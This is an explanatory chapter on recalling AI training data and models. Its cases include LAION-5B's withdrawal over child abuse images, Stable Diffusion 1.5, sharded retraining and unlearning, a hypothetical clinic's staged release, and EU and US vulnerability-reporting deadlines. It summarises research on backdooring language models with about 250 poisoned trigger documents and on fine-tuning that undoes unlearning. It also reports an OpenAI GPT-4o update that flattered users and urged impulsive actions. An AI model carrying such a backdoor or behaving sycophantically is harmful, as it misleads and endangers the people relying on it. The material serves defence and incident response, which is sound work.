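The best-documented withdrawal is that of LAION-5B, a list of image addresses used to train many image generators. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked it for child sexual abuse material. Developers had been flagging some of this material in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared hashes of the listed images with databases of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find more candidates. The researchers did not view the images but reported matches to child-protection organisations, which confirmed them where possible. 404 Media reported a total of more than 3,000 suspected images, a third of them externally validated.

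LAION, the nonprofit that publishes the list, took it offline on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg rather than from Stanford, which had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner. But LAION also had reason to look for itself. 404 Media reported that its leaders' public chats show they knew such material might get in.

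LAION took eight months to clean the dataset. Child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known images and addresses. LAION had computed a hash for each listed image in early 2023 because of the poisoning research by Carlini and colleagues, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found 2,236 matches, including 1,008 links that Stanford had validated. Many of the other links were probably dead. LAION removed all the matches, along with millions of entries that its filters flagged as suspicious, and released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024.

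Withdrawing the dataset did not remove the image generators already trained on it. Stanford had recommended that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The best-known was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had created with funding from Stability AI. It stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the report. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that it was downloaded more than 6 million times in the month before its removal.

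Runway removed the model the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

That mostly didn't happen to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model-sharing site Civitai kept it, along with hundreds of derived models. Someone uploaded it to Hugging Face again, and in November 2025 the new page showed 2.36 million downloads. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that a suit over AI-generated abuse images also names Stability AI and alleges that it released an earlier version without adequate safeguards after training on a dataset with explicit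 material.

### What an inventory entry would have changed

Hugging Face would have learned nothing new from an SBOM entry naming LAION-5B. A copy of the model card on its site includes the dataset's name and a warning that the data contains adult material. People could find out what the model was trained on, but nobody was required to act on that information.

An entry might have made more difference at Civitai, whose spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company did not know what data the model had used. A site that requires an AIBOM with every upload would have a record of the data listed for each model. It could also use the lineage entries to find derived models, if their developers had filled those entries in.

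A search by file hash would have found only exact copies. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive holds one file identical to Runway's original and another converted to lower precision, which the search would have missed.

Even a truthful entry could be too vague to show which images a model was trained on. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 trained it on subsets of the English part of LAION-5B, and only 788 of the 1,714 matches that LAION found with Stanford's hashes were in that part. Some links would also have been dead when the developers downloaded the images. If they had kept a hash of each image they used, they could have checked their training data against the child-protection lists, even after deleting the images.

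### Judging a small contamination

The 1,008 validated links made up 0.000017% of LAION-5B. A small share of deliberately poisoned data can still affect a model, so share is the wrong measure of that risk. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

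Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size tested produce gibberish when their input contained the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In fine-tuning, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the researchers used 100,000 clean examples as when they used 1,000.

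A developer therefore can't dismiss planted examples because they are rare, or rely on diluting them with good data. The figure of 250 documents is not a safety limit, since a different attack might need fewer or more. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and did not check whether they survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

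Accidental errors probably affect a model differently from deliberate poisoning. A made-up trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so the model never sees it followed by normal text. If 300 of the clinic's letters give a wrong dose, the model still sees correct doses in other letters.

It is also hard to prove that an error in the data caused an error in the output. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, asked five models 59 questions about passages of EU law that officials had later corrected. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the uncorrected one. Yet a model trained on legal texts preferred the uncorrected wording no more often than the general model it came from. The clinic's developers likewise need a comparison, because a wrong letter can resemble a wrong training example without being caused by it.

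The test depends on why the publisher withdrew the data:

| Reason for withdrawal | How to judge whether the harm reaches the model | When the developer might keep the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted examples | Test the trigger, if anyone knows it | The trigger is known and a filter reliably blocks it |
| Factual errors | Ask about the affected facts | It answers correctly, or a person checks every answer |
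| Illegal images | Check whether they were in the copy used for training | They were not in that copy |
| A person's request for erasure | Check whether the record was in the training set | The law allows it and the model does not reproduce the record |

Good behaviour in tests is not enough when a model was trained on illegal images. The IEEE Spectrum article argues that even using such a model for harmless purposes revictimises the children whose images it was trained on.

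### Retraining one shard in twenty

Retraining a large model without the bad data is thorough but expensive. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the cost by planning for removals before training. With 20 shards, or separate parts, the clinic's 40,000 letters would work like this:

1. The developers divide the letters into 20 shards of 2,000.
2. They train a separate model on each shard and pass nothing between the models.
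3. When the system runs, it combines the 20 models' answers, for instance by majority vote.

If the clinic withdraws one letter, the developers retrain one model on 1,999 letters, which is about a twentieth of the work of retraining a single model on all 39,999 that remain.

They can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into 50 slices of 40 letters. They train on the first slice, save the weights, continue with the first two slices, and so on. If the bad letter is in slice 31, they restart from the weights saved after slice 30. They have to keep 1,000 sets of weights, which would take 14 TB for full copies of a 14 GB model but far less for adapters.

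The saving shrinks quickly when bad letters are scattered. If *k* letters fall at random into 20 shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ):

| Letters withdrawn | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 60 | 19 |
| 300 | 20 |

Developers should therefore put data they are likely to withdraw together in the same shard. If all letters from one template are in one shard, a fault in the template affects only that shard. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a similar variant that uses predictions of who will ask for deletion.

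The measured savings were well below the ideal. With 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight removals from a set of purchase records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from an already trained model greatly reduced the drop in accuracy, which is encouraging for adapters because they also build on a trained model.

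Voting also works better for labels than for letters, since 20 models would write 20 different letters. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model that avoids this problem. Its developers train parts of the model separately on different owners' data, then combine them. A user can switch off one owner's part without retraining, but this also removes what the model learned from that owner's good data.

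### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data by adjusting the finished model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that most methods fine-tune the model on the unwanted text, for instance to make the model less likely to produce it. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the model may still contain the text even after it stops repeating it.

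A tester can check whether unlearning removed information from a model's weights by splitting the unwanted material in two. The tester makes the model unlearn both halves, retrains it on the first, and asks it about the second. If the model can again answer questions about the second half, the information must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a study in which more than 88% of the information came back.

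*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that an unlearning method called RMU had supposedly removed. A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model for an innocent purpose could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

Some newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model that handles images and text correctly answered 29.3% of questions about the removed material after unlearning, and 30.6% after it was retrained on 20% of that material. This is a good result, but it comes from the method's own developers, and the model recovered more when they retrained it on a larger share of the material.

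*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that multiple-choice questions can make unlearning look more successful than it is, so a tester should also have the model write free-form answers. Unlearning may be a reasonable stopgap while a developer prepares a new model, but on present evidence it should not count as deletion.

### A bad batch of clinic letters

Suppose the clinic discovers that 300 of its letters came from an old template with wrong doses for children, and withdraws them. The developers could handle it like this:

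1. **Find the models.** They check the 300 letters against the hash tree and confirm that all were in the training set. The AIBOM links that set to adapter 1.0. They also look for anything made from the adapter, such as a merged model or artificial letters that it wrote.
2. **Judge the harm.** They train a trial adapter without the 300 letters and give both versions the same new notes about children. If the old adapter gets 21 doses wrong and the trial adapter gets four, the batch is the likely cause.
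3. **Replace the data.** A pharmacist corrects 280 letters and rejects 20 for which nobody can establish the right dose. The new dataset has 39,980 letters, a new version and a new root hash.
4. **Retrain.** They train adapter 1.1 on the new dataset, starting from the unchanged base model. This takes hours, so neither sharding nor unlearning is worth the trouble.
5. **Close the case.** They mark the old dataset and adapter as withdrawn and record the test results. They also keep the hashes of the bad letters, so that a program can reject them if someone restores an old backup.

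The trial in step 2 should train both adapters with the same settings and random seed, and ideally repeat the comparison with several seeds. Otherwise, ordinary variation between training runs could look like an effect of the letters.

The clinic has fewer options if Example Lab withdraws a dataset that it used to train the base model. Until Example Lab releases a new model, the clinic can stop using the assistant or accept the risk. It might reasonably accept the risk if the withdrawn data contained errors about tax law, the assistant passed tests on medical letters, and a doctor still reads every letter. It would not be sufficient that only 0.01% of the data was bad, especially if someone planted the bad data. The clinic should name who made the decision and set a date to review it.

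### No common recall notice

The developers can mark the old letters as withdrawn in their own AIBOM, but there is no common notice that other organisations' scanners would recognise. LAION announced the withdrawal of its dataset in a blog post, so anyone who had already downloaded it would find out only by coming across the news.

Datasets often stay in use after they are withdrawn. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls these "zombie datasets" and cites research that found six popular ones still in use after deprecation. Their data can also remain in other datasets, where a search for the original name may miss it.

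*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that a dataset's creators file a standard report explaining its withdrawal, and that the repository keep the report at the dataset's permanent address. This would warn new visitors, but not a developer who has already downloaded the data and never returns to the page.

A machine-readable withdrawal notice would help only if programs checked for it. Scientific retractions already have such notices, yet Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. Gracia proposes giving each document a field that points to its correction or retraction.

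A recall notice for a dataset would need the dataset's name, version and hash, the reason and date, the replacement, and a way to identify the bad items. If those items are illegal, publishing a list of them would itself do harm. LAION avoided this by letting holders of old copies compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new version, which hides the 2,236 suspect links among tens of millions of other deletions.

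The clinic's scanner can check PyTorch 2.5.1 against a vulnerability database every morning, but it has no equivalent database for checking whether a publisher has recalled a dataset version.

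## Releasing the fix and telling those downstream

A fix protects a clinic only once the clinic installs it, and it may cause new problems there. Suppose the assistant's developers now sell to 40 clinics. They have prepared version 1.1, which upgrades PyTorch to 2.6.0 and stores the same adapter weights in a safetensors file instead of a pickle file. They could release it like this:

1. They build version 1.1, sign its files and generate a new AIBOM.
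2. They write VEX statements for versions 1.0 and 1.1.
3. They install 1.1 at two clinics.
4. They compare a few chosen measures with limits they set beforehand.
5. They extend the release to ten clinics and then to all 40, or roll it back.
6. They notify everyone who uses version 1.0 or has built something on it.

If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the notice comes first, along with a temporary measure such as turning the adapter off.

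### Records for both versions

If the developers later notice that the AIBOM for 1.0 left out a library, they should issue a corrected one, as CISA recommends, because some clinics will still be running 1.0.

*SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) lists four statuses that a VEX statement can give: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. For CVE-2025-32434, version 1.0 stays "affected" (`exploitable` in CycloneDX) and 1.1 is "fixed" (`resolved`). The developers should keep both statements available, since a scanner at a clinic that hasn't updated will look for the one about 1.0.

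From December 2027 they will also have to ask whether an update is a "substantial modification" under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which would require a new conformity assessment. According to Orrick, that depends on whether the update changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance. The PyTorch upgrade probably isn't a substantial modification, but letting the assistant send letters without a doctor's approval probably would be.

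### Two clinics first

The first two clinics should include one that treats many children and one with an unusual graphics processor, because problems are likely there. The developers could track how often doctors change the dose in a draft. Suppose doctors did so in 2% of drafts from version 1.0, and the two clinics together write 600 letters in three working days. About 12 changed doses would be normal, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 22, so the developers could have a program roll back the release at 23.

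A trial of this size can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one letter in 1,000 has a 55% chance of not appearing in 600 letters. Once all 40 clinics have the update and together write 4,000 letters a day, the same fault would appear about four times a day, so the program should keep counting faults.

Rolling back a security fix brings back the flaw, so the developers need a familiar fallback that is also safe, such as version 1.0 with the adapter turned off. The drafts would be less like the clinic's own letters, but the assistant would no longer load a pickle file.

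| Step | What a program can do | What a named person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM | Generate it and compare it with the last one | Explain unexpected differences |
| VEX | Fill in names and versions | Stand behind "fixed" or "not affected" |
| First release | Install it at two clinics | Approve it and set the measures and limits |
| Wider release | Extend a code fix if every measure is within its limit | Approve any change to the weights |
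| Rollback | Switch to the fallback when a measure crosses its limit | Decide when to try again |
| Customer notice | Find affected customers and send it | Approve the wording |
| Report to authorities | Prepare a draft | Decide whether the law requires it, and file it |

Changed weights need a person's approval at each stage because they can make letters worse in a way that none of the measures covers.

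### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

That happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
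| Sunday 27 April | User feedback and internal signals convince OpenAI that something is wrong, and late that night it changes the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid disrupting the service. Some users therefore had the faulty version for four or five days, although OpenAI already had a good version to return to.

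OpenAI's offline tests of the update looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

User approval was a poor measure of this fault because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this update, and its user trials included the same kind of ratings. A staged release can catch a fault only if the fault worsens at least one measure. At the clinic, doctors might rate a confident letter highly even if it has the wrong dose, so counting the doses they correct is a better measure, as long as they keep checking.

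The developers should also test the complete release, because OpenAI found that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### Hosted models that change without notice

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. A company that listed "GPT-4o" in its inventory would have had a correct entry throughout, but the entry would not have shown which version its staff were using on 26 April.

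The clinic has the same problem with its moderation service. If the provider switches models, the clinic's test results no longer apply to the model checking its letters, and the clinic can't roll back because it doesn't have the files. A new SBOM for every change might not help much. CISA warns that cloud software changes so often that a constant stream of SBOMs could overwhelm both sides. It suggests that an API could supply snapshots instead. The clinic could fetch the current record each morning and keep a copy whenever it changes.

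Where the provider offers version pinning, a customer can keep using one dated version until the provider retires it. This gives the clinic time to test the replacement, but the pinned version may miss fixes. The clinic should record the retirement date in its AIBOM and start testing the next version at least two months before that date. Its contract should set a minimum notice period, with an exception for emergency fixes that the provider reports within a day.

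The clinic should also ask exactly what the provider pins. OpenAI's Sunday-night change altered ChatGPT's behaviour through the system prompt while the weights stayed the same. A provider that pins only the weights could still change the system prompt, filters or settings.

### The EU's reporting deadlines

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event under the CRA. One is a vulnerability in their product that an attacker is actively exploiting, and the other is a severe incident that affects the product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three stages, and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* list what each report must contain. For an exploited vulnerability, the main items are:

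| Stage | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Manufacturer, product and a title |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Nature of the flaw and the exploit, measures taken, and measures users can take |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Severity, impact and details of the fix |

For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers file all reports through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, which passes them to the national incident response team and to ENISA. ENISA planned no API for the launch, so a person has to file each report. The early warning doesn't need a CVE number, which flaws in models rarely have.

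The 24 hours start when the manufacturer has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain. ENISA's reporting platform opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). ENISA upgraded the platform on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, so manufacturers should check the current form. Either way, they need their own record of when they became aware.

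Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies, and that it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. According to the Act's recitals, however, authorities can't fine microenterprises or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### US federal deadlines

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 in June. Civilian agencies must follow the directive's deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. Certified cloud providers must follow matching rules from the same day, but those that agree to a corrective plan have a grace period until 7 March 2027.

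Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists four factors that agencies use to set the deadline for a fix: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. If all four indicate the higher risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* gives the deadline as 14 days for most other flaws in the catalogue and 60 days for lower-risk combinations of these factors, while the rest can wait for the next upgrade.

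According to Paubox, only 1% of vulnerabilities at one large agency that CISA analysed had the shortest deadline, three days, and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

Under CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases, staff should copy the contents of the computer's memory, which are lost when it is switched off, before installing the patch. They should complete both steps within 24 hours of the flaw's listing and report by the end of the third day on whether anyone broke in. For an AI system, they should also save the weight files, prompts and logs before replacing anything.

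The directive doesn't bind contractors directly, though agencies may write it into contracts. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the directive doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch.

### Does a flaw in the weights start these clocks?

The EU rules leave some doubt about whether they cover flaws in a model's weights. The CRA defines software as computer code, and a March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says this generally means machine code or source code, which weights are not. However, the Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product" (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), and the assistant as a whole is clearly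 a product. If an attacker used a backdoor in its base model, the developers should therefore assume that they have to report it.

In the United States, CISA catalogues flaws by CVE number. It also rates each CVE on its technical impact and whether attacks can be automated, so an agency would have little official information about a backdoor that had no CVE number.

| Event | EU report? | US federal deadline? |
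|---|---|---|
| An attacker exploits the PyTorch flaw | Yes | Yes, depending on the four answers |
| An attacker triggers a backdoor in the base model | Probably | Probably not, without a CVE |
| Hidden text in a doctor's notes makes the assistant leak another patient's letter | Arguable | Only if the application's flaw has a CVE |
| The assistant writes an adult dose for a child, with no attacker involved | No | No |

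The last event could do the most harm to a patient, but neither deadline applies to it. The developers should set their own deadline for such faults, for example 24 hours to warn every clinic.

Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain. Orrick notes that the Commission's guidance isn't binding. Moderation providers may have no duty to report, because the CRA usually doesn't cover software that customers only access remotely.

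Retraining a model can take weeks, even where a deadline applies. Under FedRAMP, a flaw no longer needs a full fix by the deadline if the cloud provider first reduces its risk, for instance by making it unreachable from the internet. Adding a filter or disabling an adapter could similarly reduce the risk from a flaw in a model's weights.

### Telling those who built on the old version

Manufacturers also have to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, what users can do about it. Under the Act's text on Springlex, this information should be in a structured, machine-readable format where appropriate. A VEX statement would suit the PyTorch flaw. For a flaw in weights, the developers can send a short file that lists the affected hashes, the parent model, the temporary measure and the corrected version, and includes a test that reproduces the fault.

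The notice needn't be public at first. The European Commission's draft lets manufacturers share the technical details only with the customers concerned if publishing them would help attackers. If a manufacturer fails to tell its users in time, the national response team may tell them instead.

The assistant's developers know their 40 customers, but Example Lab doesn't know everyone who downloaded its base model, and most derived models on Hugging Face have no parent listed. The lab can post a notice on the model's page and send one to the owners of derived models that list it as the parent. It should keep the old commit's hash in the notice even if it deletes the files, because responders will need the hash to recognise copies. It also has to warn owners of derived models in the notice that they must repair and test their own versions.

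Developers should also notify those upstream. From December 2027 the CRA will require manufacturers to report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and to share any fix they have written. The draft suggests a merge request, which works for code but not for weights. If the developers found a backdoor in the base model, they could help Example Lab most by sending it the trigger and a test.

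### How long old versions stay in use

Many organisations will not act on a notice quickly. According to Paubox, organisations fully fixed 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover software in general, and comparable ones for inference servers are hard to find.

For models, the best available evidence of use is download counts, such as those for the re-uploaded copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. But a download doesn't prove that anyone still runs the model, and one person may download it many times. The assistant's developers can get better figures for their own product by having each installation send a daily report of its version and file hashes that leaves out any letters.

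### From alert to closure

In this invented case, an attacker replaces the adapter at one of the 40 clinics in November 2026. All the clinics are in the EU and still run version 1.0, and version 1.1 is not yet ready.

| When | What happens | Record an auditor should find |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 9 Nov, 08:10 | A daily check finds an adapter whose hash is not in the AIBOM. The clinic disconnects the computer without switching it off and calls the developers. | The alert, the file and a copy of the computer's memory |
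| Mon 9 Nov, 14:00 | A developer confirms that the file used CVE-2025-32434 to run code. | A note of the time, the evidence and who made the decision |
| Mon 9 Nov, 17:00 | The developers turn off the adapter at all 40 clinics and send a notice with a VEX statement. | The notice and each clinic's confirmation |
| Tue 10 Nov, 11:00 | The incident lead files the early warning, due at 14:00. | A copy with the time of filing |
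| Wed 11 Nov | The developers build and test version 1.1. | Test results, the new AIBOM, signatures and VEX statements |
| Thu 12 Nov, 10:00 | The lead files the 72-hour notification, due at 14:00, and approves 1.1 for two clinics. | A copy, the approval and the limits for rollback |
| Tue 17 Nov | Doctors have changed 13 doses in 600 letters, so the lead approves ten clinics. | The counts and the approval |
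| Thu 19 Nov | The lead approves the other 30 clinics, and 37 of the 40 now run 1.1. | The version and hashes at each clinic |
| Fri 20 Nov | The lead files the final report. | A copy, with the cause and details of the fix |
| Mon 30 Nov | The last three clinics update, and the lead closes the case. | Matching hashes from all 40 clinics and a signed closure note |

The deadline for the final report depends on what counts as a fix. ENISA counts 14 days from a "corrective measure", but the Commission's draft counts them from a "corrective or mitigating measure". Turning off the adapter on 9 November could count as a mitigating measure, so the developers worked to the earlier possible deadline, 23 November.

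The attacker may have read patient letters, so the clinic may have to report the incident under EU data protection law. It also has to find out how the attacker replaced the file. If the attacker used a stolen staff password, that password will still work after version 1.1 fixes the PyTorch flaw, so the lead should keep the case open until the clinic has changed the password.

An auditor can check the file by choosing one clinic at random and hashing the adapter it runs today. The hash should match the one in the AIBOM for 1.1, and the date the clinic first reported that hash should match the release record.
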